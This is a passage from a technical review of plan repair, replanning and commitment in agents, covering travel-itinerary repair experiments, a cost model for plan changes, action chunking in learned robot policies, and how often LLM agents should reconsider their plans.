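| Edits per successful repair | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Itinerary kept | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| **Two or three disruptions:** success | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Edits per successful repair | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Itinerary kept | 57% | 87% | 86% |

On single disruptions, full replanning and hierarchical repair differed by one case in 500. Full replanning made between five and six more edits per trip, at least partly because its objective did not reward keeping the old itinerary. Penalising changes might therefore have reduced the number of extra edits without a switch to repair.

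With several disruptions, the replanner repaired 186 trips and the hierarchical repairer 178, which is weak evidence of a real difference. Both repaired the same 167 trips, the replanner alone repaired 19 more, and the hierarchical repairer alone repaired 11. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The replanner's lead also depended on its language model. With DeepSeek or Qwen, it repaired about 85% of the trips, fewer than the hierarchical repairer.

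The two methods failed on mostly different trips, so a system could try repair first and replan only if repair failed. On the trips with several disruptions, this approach would have succeeded in 197 of 200 cases, with about 2.8 edits on average. The system would need a reliable check that a repaired itinerary is valid. It would also need a short time limit, because the hierarchical repairer ran for the full 300 seconds on 12 trips without finding an answer. Its other runs averaged about 2.4 seconds, so a much shorter limit would probably have lost few repairs.

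Yuan and colleagues caution that the methods also differed in their search limits and in the options they could consider, so the results do not isolate the effect of repair. All the disruptions were artificial, and those in the compound cases occurred together instead of one after another.

### A price for each changed action

Tewari models the choice as a trade-off between plan quality, the resources used in planning and the trouble that changes cause for other people. The model is theoretical, with no experiments on deployed agents and no parameters fitted to data. Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, and discloses possibly holding personal investments whose value the topic could affect.

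Let $d$ be the depth of the damage, the share of the plan's actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. Repair costs $c_R(d)$ and gives a plan worth $\Delta(d)$ less than the best new one. A new plan costs $c_P$. The two options differ from the old plan by distances $D_R$ and $D_P$, which count every action removed and every action added. If each of these changes costs other people $\sigma$, then repair is better when

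$$\sigma \ge \sigma^* = \frac{\Delta(d) + c_R(d) - c_P}{D_P - D_R}$$

The top line is the new plan's advantage before counting disruption, and the bottom line is the number of extra changes it makes.

In Tewari's baseline, a plan has 30 actions and the best new plan is worth 40. When the damage affects half the plan, repair costs 2.61 and gives up 2.83 in quality, while a new plan costs 3. Repair makes 3.75 changes and replanning makes 24, so

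$$\sigma^* = \frac{2.83 + 2.61 - 3}{24 - 3.75} \approx 0.12$$

If each change costs others more than 0.12, or 0.3% of the plan's value, the agent should keep the worse, repaired plan.

The penalty for changing the plan has to be higher for repair to remain the better choice as the damage grows. With no penalty, repair is better until the damage reaches 32% of the plan. With a penalty of 0.25, the limit is 65%, and above 0.67 repair is better than a new plan even if nothing in the old one still works.

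Giving up is the best choice when repairing the plan and making a new one are both worth less than the alternative. Suppose handing the job to a person is worth 30. With a penalty of 0.4 per change, a new plan is worth only $40 - 3 - 24 \times 0.4 = 27.4$. The agent should then repair the plan if the damage is at most about 66% and hand over the job if the damage is greater.

The agent may have to spend effort to find out how deep the damage is. This inspection is worthwhile only if the result could change the agent's decision. Suppose there is no penalty for changing the plan. If the depth is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, the agent should repair at 10% and replan at 60%, and knowing the depth is worth 1.2. If the depth is either 50% or 70%, the agent should replan in both cases, so the inspection is worth nothing.

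### Long chains and accumulated patches

A single broken step does more damage in a plan whose steps depend on one another. In a chain of 12 steps, a break at the first step affects all 12 and a break at the last affects only one, for an average of 6.5. If the same 12 steps form three separate chains of four, a break affects 2.5 steps on average. In general the average is

$$1 + \frac{R}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. $R$ is 66 for the single chain and 18 for the three short ones.

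With the baseline costs and no charge for changes, a new plan is worth making when a break affects at least four of the 12 steps. Nine of the 12 possible breaks in the single chain do so, but only three of the 12 in the short chains. A planner can therefore make its plans easier to repair by avoiding unnecessary dependencies. The formula can overstate the damage because it counts every step that needs checking, even if the step doesn't have to change. For example, a replacement flight that lands at the same time as the old one leaves the rest of the trip intact.

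Repeated repairs can also make a plan harder to work with. A traveller who keeps replacing flights and hotels one at a time may end up with a route that nobody would have chosen at the start. Tewari calls this patch debt and assumes that each repair adds to the cost of running the plan.

Suppose a plan breaks once a week. A repair costs 2, a new plan costs 10, and every patch in the plan adds 1 to its weekly running cost. The average weekly cost depends on how many repairs the agent makes before it rebuilds:

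| Repairs between new plans | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly cost | 10 | 6.5 | 5.67 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.83 |

The agent does best if it repairs the plan three times and rebuilds it at the fourth break. If the extra running cost never rose above 3 a week, repairing forever would be slightly better, with an average cost approaching 5. Some repairs simplify a plan and reduce its extra running cost, so an agent that only counts repairs could rebuild too early.

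If every revision has a fixed cost, it can also be best to leave minor damage alone. The agent then continues with a plan it would not choose if starting afresh. In most of Tewari's simulations, it was worth tolerating more damage when disruptions were more frequent, because a repaired plan would soon break again.

### When new plans cost almost nothing

Language models are making it easier to produce new plans. When planning takes no effort ($c_P = 0$), the penalty on changes needed to justify repairing a half-damaged plan rises from 0.12 to 0.27. Tewari proves that if changes also carry no penalty, the agent should make a new plan at every disturbance, however small, and concludes that coordination with others is then the only reason to keep a plan.

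The proof's assumptions leave out several other reasons. It assumes that a new plan will be the best one available, but Tewari's appendix allows planning to fail, and even a small risk of failure matters. Suppose planning is free but fails 10% of the time, leaving the agent with an alternative worth 20. A new plan is then worth 38 on average, and with the baseline costs, a reliable repair is better until the damage reaches about 24%.

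Switching to a new plan can also waste time or money, even if computing it takes no effort and nobody else relies on the old one. A robot has to brake and turn, and a traveller may lose a deposit. In Tewari's model of repeated disruptions, such losses justify keeping a damaged plan.

The basic model also assumes that the agent knows how good each plan is. Without that knowledge, the robot in the open field, with its two nearly equal depots, could change course at every misleading reading if it replanned freely. A planner with present bias has another reason to commit, since free replanning gives it more chances to put off sending its parcel. Both reasons apply even when no one else depends on the plan.

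The model is more convincing as a warning that the heavy computation needed for planning may have been keeping some plans stable by accident. In the travel tests, the full replanner needed only one language-model call and about 1,400 tokens (pieces of text) per single-disruption case, and it made more than six edits where one was usually enough. But even when planning takes little computation, repair may not. The local editor used about 23,500 tokens per case, 17 times as many, to make its single edit. An agent choosing between these two methods to minimise computation would have picked the full replanner and changed a third of the trip. The hierarchical repairer used less computation than either on single disruptions, but it needs a task tree to work from.

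## Joining successive action sequences in learned robot policies

A margin or a switching penalty requires a score for each plan, and plan repair requires a record of the plan's parts. Many robots now run on a neural network, called a policy, that provides neither. Engineers record people doing a task by controlling the robot remotely, then train the policy to predict their next movements from the camera images and the robot's joint positions. The policy outputs movements without estimating how good they are.

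Such a policy can dither even if its cameras are perfect, because people do the same task in different ways. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, give the example of a robot that has to push a T-shaped block from below. Its hand can get there by going round the block on the left or the right. A policy that samples a new action at every step may move left, then right, then left again.

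If the policy goes left with probability $p$, two independent draws disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for an even split and 18% for $p = 0.9$. As on the depot track, progress can end the dithering, because once the hand is well to the left of the block, nearly every demonstration from that position continues left.

Pauses in demonstrations cause a different fault. Suppose every demonstrator grips a drawer handle, waits five steps and then pulls. The camera image hardly changes during the wait, so a policy that sees only the current image learns to wait with probability 5/6 at each step. If it always takes the most likely action, it never pulls, and if it samples its actions, it pulls immediately 17% of the time and waits ten steps or more 16% of the time.

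### Action chunks

An action chunk is a short sequence of $H$ actions that a policy predicts at once. The commitment length $s$ is the number of those actions the robot carries out before the policy predicts again. If a policy is equally likely to choose either way round the block and draws separately for each of 100 actions, it changes side 49.5 times on average, ignoring the robot's progress. Drawing once for each of ten ten-action chunks reduces the average to 4.5 changes, all of which occur where one chunk meets the next. *WarmPrior* (2026) shows the same pattern in a simulated vehicle that can pass above or below each obstacle.

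Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, introduced chunking to this field with a method called Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT). They tested it on two simulated tasks, each learned once from scripted demonstrations and once from human ones. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, which last two seconds. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, when the robot acted with almost no new observations. Later policies do far better with single actions, so the size of ACT's gain is mainly of historical interest.

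To smooth the joins, ACT predicts a new chunk at every step and averages all the predictions it has made for the present moment. This is temporal ensembling. The weights are

$$w_i = e^{-m i}$$

where $i = 0$ is the oldest prediction, so the newest one counts least. With $m = 0.1$ and four predictions, the shares from oldest to newest are 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%.

With 100 overlapping predictions, this makes the robot slow to react. If something unexpected happens, the predictions made afterward take about 62 steps to reach half the total weight with $m = 0.01$ and about 93 with $m = 0.1$, or 1.2 and 1.9 seconds at 50 steps a second. Ensembling added only 3.3 percentage points to ACT's success rate, but it is still in use. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes a robot controller that applies the original rule with $m = 0.1$.

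### Why averaging can fail

Averaging successive chunks can lead a robot straight into an obstacle, as averaging paths round a pillar does. If one chunk passes the obstacle on the left, at +1, and the next passes it on the right, at −1, their mean is 0, where the obstacle is.

Averaging many chunks only spreads the problem over more steps. Suppose the obstacle extends from −0.5 to +0.5 and the policy switches permanently from left (+1) to right (−1). With a plain average of 100 predictions, the target $n$ steps after the switch is $1 - 2n/100$. The target lies inside the obstacle from step 25 to step 75, so the robot aims at the obstacle for one second. Averaging avoids a sudden jump from +1 to −1, which would be too violent for the motors, but it leads to a collision.

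ACT probably mostly avoids large disagreements between successive chunks because it makes no random draw when it runs. It sets its random input, which represents the demonstrator's style, to zero, so the same image always gives the same chunk. Successive chunks then differ mostly through small errors, which averaging reduces.

In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) tested averaging by temporal ensembling. To ensure that the data contained several strategies, they trained six expert controllers for each simulated task and mixed the controllers' demonstrations. Temporal ensembling did poorly throughout, even when the policy computed its chunks instantly.

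Averaging can also hurt a policy that has only one strategy. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) tested a version that gives more weight to predictions that resemble each other, which should avoid averaging a plan to go left with a plan to go right. On long tasks, it still lowered a strong policy's success rate from 95.4% to 90.6%. The paper attributes this to drift, because each average differs slightly from the latest plan and the differences add up.

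### Choosing a chunk that matches the last one

Chi and colleagues' method generates a chunk by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The starting noise helps determine which strategy the chunk follows, so the whole chunk goes either left or right. The robot carries out part of the chunk and then generates another. Carrying out eight actions at a time worked best on most of their tasks, because the robot was less consistent with fewer and reacted too slowly with more. On a real robot that pushed the T-shaped block, the method succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 20% for the best older method.

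Each new chunk still starts from fresh noise. *SEAM* (2026) points out that two successive chunks can therefore follow incompatible strategies even if the scene has hardly changed.

Bidirectional Decoding, by Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), deals with this by drawing many chunks at every step and choosing among them. Its first criterion, backward coherence, is the distance from the chunk chosen one step earlier, over the moments that both cover:

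$$L_B = \sum_{\tau=0}^{l-1} \rho^{\tau}\,\bigl\|a^{(t)}_{t+\tau} - a^{(t-1)}_{t+\tau}\bigr\|$$

Here $a^{(t)}_{t+\tau}$ is the action for time $t+\tau$ in the chunk drawn at time $t$, $l$ sets how many time steps the sum covers, and $\rho$ gives later actions less weight. Suppose +1 means left, the last chunk has +1 for three more steps, and $\rho = 0.5$. A candidate with +0.9 at each step has a distance of $0.1 \times 1.75 = 0.175$, and one with −1 has a distance of 3.5, so the robot picks the first and stays on the left. If each candidate is equally likely to go left or right, 16 draws almost always include at least one on the left.

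This resembles a penalty for departing from the previous plan, but it can only choose among the sequences the policy draws. If a box blocks the left side and the policy has learned to avoid boxes, all the new draws go right and the robot changes sides at once. The method can fail when the policy is nearly but not completely reliable. If each draw still has a 5% chance of going left, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 does, and backward coherence alone would pick a draw that goes left.

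A second criterion, forward contrast, is meant to reduce such mistakes. It favours candidates close to other draws from the trained policy and far from draws from an early, half-trained copy. Across seven simulated tasks, the two criteria together raised success by 32% relative to drawing one chunk and carrying out its first action. In one timing test, drawing 16 chunks instead of one increased computing time from 13 to 26 milliseconds.

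### Computing the next chunk while the robot moves

Large policies take much longer than that. They are often vision-language-action models, which have billions of parameters and take images and written instructions as input. If the robot stops to wait for each chunk, its motion is jerky. If it keeps moving, the new chunk arrives late and is based on outdated observations.

Real-Time Chunking, the method of Black and colleagues, starts computing the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. If the computation takes $d$ steps, the robot will carry out the next $d$ actions of the old chunk in the meantime, so the method fixes those actions as the beginning of the new chunk. It then fills in the rest to match, the way image software fills a hole in a photograph.

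Take a chunk of 16 actions, a delay of 4 steps and a commitment of 5:

| Actions in the new chunk | Weight on agreeing with the old chunk |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4, which the robot carries out during the computation | 1 |
| 5 to 11, which the old chunk also covers | falls from 0.71 to 0.01 |
| 12 to 16, which lie beyond the old chunk | 0 |

The middle group matters because a short fixed beginning may fit both strategies. Two steps straight ahead could lead left or right, and the remaining old actions show which way the robot was going to turn. Because these weights are soft, the new chunk can depart from the old one if the latest image warrants it. At each noise-removal step, the method estimates the finished chunk, measures its weighted difference from the old one and adjusts the result to reduce that difference.

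Black and colleagues simulated 12 tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing, with delays of 0 to 4 steps and 2,048 runs for each setting. Real-Time Chunking was the most robust to delay, and its lead over Bidirectional Decoding grew as the delay increased.

They then tested a two-armed robot on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The robot ran π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence, where they work. Each chunk of actions covered one second in 50 steps, and the normal delay was about 6 steps. They also ran tests with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, which raised the total to about 11 or 16 steps.

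| Method | Normal delay | 100 or 200 ms added |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait for each chunk | works, with pauses | slows in proportion to the delay |
| Temporal ensembling | works | shakes until the robot's protective stop triggers |
| Real-Time Chunking | highest average throughput | no loss of throughput |

Throughput is the share of the task completed per unit of time. Real-Time Chunking's lead in throughput over stopping and waiting was statistically significant only with the added delays. Excluding the pauses, Real-Time Chunking still finished tasks sooner, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. The 480 runs took 28 hours, but each combination of task, method and delay had only ten runs, so the results for single tasks are less certain than the averages.

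The matching raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, which lengthens the delay it is meant to hide. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) moved the work into training in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*. They gave the network the first few actions of a chunk, varied their number at random to imitate different delays, and trained it to predict the rest. On a real robot, the total delay fell from 135 to 108 milliseconds, while success and speed at building boxes and making espresso stayed about the same. In simulation, the new version did better at delays of two steps or more and very slightly worse at shorter delays. It does not use the soft weights, and engineers have to choose the range of delays before training.

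*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), an openly released model, also starts each chunk with actions from the previous one, and it computes each chunk in 80 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) points out that in both versions of Real-Time Chunking, the actions line up in time but the network still uses the robot's position from the start of the computation, and the arm has moved since then. *FutureRTC* (2026) adds a small module that predicts what the robot will observe when the new chunk takes over.

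### Why chunks limit the build-up of errors

A policy that learns from demonstrations is trained mostly on situations that skilled people get into. A small error takes the robot slightly off their path, where the policy is less reliable and makes a larger error. Zhao and colleagues argued that executing actions in chunks, or short sequences, helps by reducing the number of decisions. But a robot can't correct its errors in the middle of a chunk, so it is unclear why chunks help overall.

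Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the robot is stable without feedback. Their definition compares two runs with states $x$ and $x'$ and actions $u$ and $u'$. The system is stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

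$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le C\rho^{t-1}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{t-1-k}\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

In words, the effect of any difference in starting point or action fades over time.

For example, suppose a deviation from the demonstrated path halves at every step if the robot does not react to it. The policy was not trained on such deviations, and its wrong reaction adds back 70% of the deviation. If the robot replans at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 each time and is 9,100 times as large after 50 steps. If the robot instead commits to a chunk of four actions, and only the first contains the wrong reaction, the deviation at the next replan is $1.2 \times 0.5^3 = 0.15$ times its former size. This benefit depends on the later actions being good. If all four contained the same error, the deviation would grow by a factor of 1.375 per chunk.

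Committing to a sequence of actions is harmful when uncorrected deviations grow. If a deviation grows by half at every step, four steps without feedback make it about five times as large.

Many robot arms meet the condition because their policies output target positions, and a fast controller in each joint pulls the arm towards the target. Balancing and throwing tasks controlled by force may not meet it, which could be one reason Real-Time Chunking always did better with a shorter commitment in Black and colleagues' simulations.

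*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a way to test whether a given situation is stable. The tester disturbs one action by the policy's typical error, replays the following actions unchanged and measures whether the deviation shrinks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when the system is unstable, no method of training on ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in the deviation. To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues propose adding noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the data include recoveries.

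Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, question whether chunking helps because the policy commits to a sequence of actions. They tested a delayed policy, which never commits to a sequence because it computes a new action at every step, but from an image several steps old. They also took the overlapping predictions of a chunking policy and, at each step, either picked one at random or averaged them.

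| Method | Success on 90 household tasks (Libero-90) | Success at hanging a tool |
|---|---|---|
| New action from the current image | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| New action from an old image | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Random pick from overlapping chunks | 93.6% | 71.8% |
| Average of overlapping chunks | 92.7% | 42.2% |

The random pick came close to chunking or beat it on both, although it can change chunks at every step. Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of this to the use of older images, which look more like the demonstrations because the robot had drifted less when it took them. A policy that uses old images can also reproduce pauses. They prove that, for smooth and predictable dynamics, chunks and delayed images have the same worst-case bound on accumulated error, provided the policy predicts the later actions accurately.

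These results weaken the case that commitment prevents errors from building up, but they provide little evidence about dithering, because Lazzati and colleagues found that their policies rarely had several distinct strategies for the same image. Picking a prediction at random is harmless if they all agree, but it would bring the dithering back if half went left and half went right. An engineer can check which case applies by sampling a few dozen chunks for one image and seeing whether they fall into separate groups.

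### How long to commit

Suppose a robot takes a new image every $s$ steps and needs $d$ steps to compute a chunk. If something changes just after an image is taken, it can take up to $s + d$ steps to affect the robot's movement. With $s = 25$, $d = 6$ and 50 steps a second, that is 0.62 seconds. Real-Time Chunking requires $s$ to be at least $d$, so this maximum wait can't fall below $2d$, which is 0.24 seconds for a delay of 6 steps and 0.64 seconds for a delay of 16. Once $s$ equals $d$, the robot can react sooner only if it computes chunks faster.

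Whether a wait of that length matters depends on how often the world departs from the prediction. Liu and colleagues added increasing noise to the movements of a simulated robot that pushed the T-shaped block:

| Method | No noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out each chunk before replanning | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Replan at every step | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Replan at every step with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

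Long commitment works best without noise because it keeps to one strategy, but reacting matters more as noise increases. Matching successive chunks recovers part of what frequent replanning loses, though without noise it still performs worse than executing the whole chunk. In a simpler test, a policy had to imitate a demonstrator who walked along a line and paused halfway. The best commitment length was ten steps when every move succeeded, five when 20% of moves failed and one when 40% failed. An intermediate length was best at moderate noise, as it can be in Committed Horizon Control.

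Noise also varies within a task. An arm crossing empty space can commit for longer than one about to touch something. *PACE* (2026) sets the length of the commitment from the shape of the predicted motion. In one shoe-placing run, this length ranged from 37 steps during the approach to 14 near a slow transition. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) samples several chunks, predicts the outcome of each, and commits for as long as the predicted outcomes agree.

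*Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) reports a large gain on three real tasks from varying how much of each action chunk the robot carries out before replanning. The robot decides this by predicting the chunk's consequences. It succeeded in 74.4% of trials and replanned about 13 times per run. When it always carried out 30 steps, it replanned nearly as often, about 12 times per run, but succeeded in only 40.0% of trials. Reducing this to 10 steps tripled the number of replans but raised success to just 41.1%. On these tasks, the timing of replanning affected success far more than its frequency did.

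## Choosing how often an agent reconsiders its plan

A robot arm commits to a chunk of movements for about a second. An agent that searches a website or organises a trip can follow one plan for much longer, and reconsidering that plan takes time and money each time. Philosophers were asking how often a planner should reconsider before engineers ran tests, first on simple simulated robots and later on language models.

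### Closing a question

The philosopher Bratman argues that intentions help planners who have limited time and computing power and need to coordinate with others. Someone who has decided to drive to the airport can stop comparing the car with the train, and a friend who expects a lift can plan around that decision. Neither benefit lasts if the driver reopens the question at every junction, so an intention has to resist reconsideration.

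One objection is that the planner may then keep a plan it would reject if it thought again, which looks irrational. This resembles what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", following a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good. Bratman replies by assessing the habit instead of the single case. If a habit of leaving plans alone works well overall, it can be rational to act on it without deliberating. He restricts this defence to cases where the planner does not deliberate, so it does not justify keeping a plan after the planner has reopened the question and can see that another plan is better.

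Suppose the effort of reconsidering lowers a planner's score by 1, and in one case out of twenty reconsidering finds a change that raises the score by 10. The average benefit is 0.5, so a planner that always reconsiders loses 0.5 per case on average, while one that never reconsiders stays at 0. A planner can do better than both by first running a quick check to decide whether to reconsider. If the check lowers the score by 0.1, catches 80% of the useful changes and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases, the planner gains an average of 0.4 from useful changes and loses 0.1 to the check and 0.135 to reconsidering, for a net gain of 0.165.

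The 1988 design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack includes a check of this kind. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* explains that the agent normally ignores any option that conflicts with its plan, but a "filter override" lets some through for consideration. Suppose you have booked a trip to a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near home. If the concert triggers the override, you consider it, but you may still decide to go to New York. To be useful, the check has to take less effort than full deliberation, so it will sometimes be wrong. Cariani proposes that the agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to assess.

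### Bold and cautious agents

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world for testing such policies. A robot moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes, while the world changes unpredictably. They expected the best policy to depend on the environment.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured the share of available points each agent collected. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents did better when it changed fast, provided that planning took little time.

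A small model shows why both conditions matter. Suppose every hole is ten steps away, a step takes one unit of time, and each hole has a fixed chance of vanishing in each unit. The bold agent plans once and learns on arrival whether the hole is still there. The cautious agent replans before every step. A third agent plans once but can see, without using any time, when its target vanishes. It then plans a route to another hole.

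| Time to make a plan | Chance that a hole vanishes, per unit of time | Bold: holes reached in 100 units | Cautious | Watches its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.9 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1% | 8.1 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.9 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

When planning takes as long as a step, the cautious agent needs 20 units to reach a hole instead of 11, so more holes vanish before it gets there. It then does worse than the bold agent even in the fast-changing world, where one might expect caution to help. The third agent does best in every row because it spends time replanning only in response to the one event that matters. The model leaves out nearer holes that appear along the way, which would favour the cautious agent.

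In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent choose for itself as it went along. Before each step, their agent treats deliberation as one more possible action and estimates its value:

$$\hat U(\text{deliberate}) = \text{expected benefit of a revised action} - \text{cost of the time spent}$$

The agent deliberates if it estimates that deliberating is worth more than taking the next planned step, and otherwise it acts. In Tileworld, an agent using this rule did better than agents with fixed policies. But it needed to know in advance how the world tends to change, and the calculation assumed that this pattern stayed the same. Cariani objects that detailed proposals for when to reconsider have either been too specific to one task or required too much computation.

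### Planning too often with a language model

Many language-model agents are cautious by default, because the common ReAct method prompts the model to reason before every action. Paglieri and colleagues tested whether this helps. They had Llama-3.3-70B plan at every step, at longer intervals (every second, fourth or eighth step, and so on), or never, and ran each setting from 100 random starts. The two tasks were Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and finding a target in a network while seeing only the nearby part of it.

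Planning at intermediate frequencies gave the best results on both tasks. In Crafter, planning every four steps earned a reward of 0.379, compared with 0.349 for planning at every step and 0.343 for never planning, and it used 70% fewer tokens than planning at every step. In the network task, the agent that planned at every step returned to the node it had been on two steps earlier more often than any other agent, and it succeeded less often than agents that planned less. The agent that never planned also backtracked a lot, so plans reduced backtracking when the agent kept them for a few steps.

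This looks like dithering, but constant planning also adds text to the model's input, which may distract the model from what matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly for a reason unrelated to changing plans. It confused the marker for a plan with the markers it uses for its own reasoning.

Instructing the models to "plan only when necessary" failed because they tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose when to plan. They first had the 70B model play 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at intervals that varied from 2 to 12 steps, and trained the small model to imitate it. They then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for doing well in the game.

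| Small model after reinforcement learning | Reward in Crafter | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| No examples first, never plans | 0.274 | 505 |
| No examples first, chooses when to plan | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Examples first, never plans | 0.298 | 878 |
| Examples first, chooses when to plan | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Without the examples, the small model performed worse when it was free to plan. With them, it slightly outscored the much larger untrained model and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, as classified by a language model, up from 16% and 35% before reinforcement learning. About two in five of the trained agent's plans fell into neither group.

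In early experiments, penalizing agents for frequent planning, long answers and invalid actions often led them to stop planning altogether. In a later test, a small penalty per token reduced planning without changing the score much.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so four steps is a poor guide for a current agent. The figure also did not hold for both of the larger models. In the network task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it never planned or planned only once at the start, perhaps because the task was easy enough for it to do without a plan. A designer would have to repeat the comparison on the model they plan to use.

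### Planning past what the agent has seen

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents running on the more recent models Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The agents had to fetch a coin from a known room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. With short commitment, an agent planned only as far as it had observed, such as into the next unexplored room. With long commitment, it guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned only when the simulator rejected a move. Some agents also received statistics about the buildings, for example that room 2 was directly east of room 1 in 86% of them.

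The averages over the three models, when each wrote its own plans, were:

| Commitment | Model calls per problem | Failed attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.4 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Long, no statistics | 3.8 | 2.8 | 99% |
| Long, with statistics | 2.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Long at first, then short after failures, with statistics | 2.9 | 1.05 | 100% |

With the statistics, long commitment saved 1.8 calls, or about 40%, but added 1.5 failed attempts. It is therefore worthwhile if a failed attempt is less bad than about 1.2 extra calls. Without the statistics, it is worthwhile only if a failed attempt is less bad than about a fifth of an extra call. A wrong click that the agent can undo might meet the first condition, but a spoiled laboratory sample would meet neither.

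The 40% overstates what commitment alone achieved, because the agents with short commitment never received the statistics. A second task, moving an object between rooms in a simulated house, gives a fairer comparison because no agent received statistics, though those with long commitment could guess from common sense where things might be. Long commitment cut DeepSeek's calls by 33% and Qwen's by 38%, again with more failed attempts.

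The statistics were also accurate, since Huang and colleagues had calculated them from the test problems. The models relied heavily on them, treating likely connections almost as facts. In another version of the task, the model wrote a formal description of the building and a separate program found the route. Gemini's descriptions contradicted information it already had 0.47 times per problem without the statistics and 0.79 times with them. In some cases it restored a likely connection after observing that it did not exist. An agent that does this can repeat the same mistake however often it replans.

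### A new plan after looking around

Replanning can help a lot when the first plan was based on guesses. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. The agent split each task into subgoals. If it repeatedly failed at one, it could replan once, either continuing from the last subgoal it had completed or starting over.

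With GPT-5-nano, this one round of replanning substantially raised the share of subgoals completed and the share of tasks that succeeded. But the new plans were less similar to those based on expert annotations, and the share of the agent's steps that matched a human step fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. The agent made the new plans after exploring the site, so it could fit them to the pages it had found, and a plan that differed from the reference wasn't necessarily worse. Part of the improvement may have come from having a second try. The test allowed only one replan, so it can't show when further replanning would stop helping.

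A new plan also can't make up for poor execution. Even when GPT-5-nano followed the human plans, it completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of them. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and in 10.4% of failures it had repeated the same action more than three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst of the three models at carrying out plans, gained very little from replanning. An agent that can't operate a drop-down menu needs a better way to operate it, because a new plan will only lead back to the same menu.

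### What should trigger a new plan

**Fixed intervals.** An agent that replans every $k$ steps is simple to build and test, but its schedule doesn't adjust to events. With $k = 20$, the agent replans about ten steps, on average, after a change that comes at a random moment, and it replans needlessly when nothing has changed.

Short intervals are especially harmful when the world keeps changing while the model computes. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, simulated robots that rescue objects from fires, floods and high winds. Most such simulators pause while the model computes. When the simulation kept running instead, the share of value that GPT-5 rescued from fires fell from 73% to 35%, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's share fell from 71% to 18%. Claude took almost ten seconds per decision, and its robot spent 86% of the time waiting for an answer.

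**Event triggers.** The agent can instead replan when something specific happens, such as a rejected action or the loss of its target. The third Tileworld agent was so efficient because it did this. But an event trigger misses any event its designer didn't include. A better option can appear without breaking anything in the current plan, and many errors don't set off a trigger. In Huang and colleagues' building, in 20% of planning rounds, agents with long commitment entered a different room from the one they had planned to enter. The simulator accepted the move, so they carried on, and a later move in the same plan almost always failed. Comparing the result of each step with the expected result would have caught the error one step earlier.

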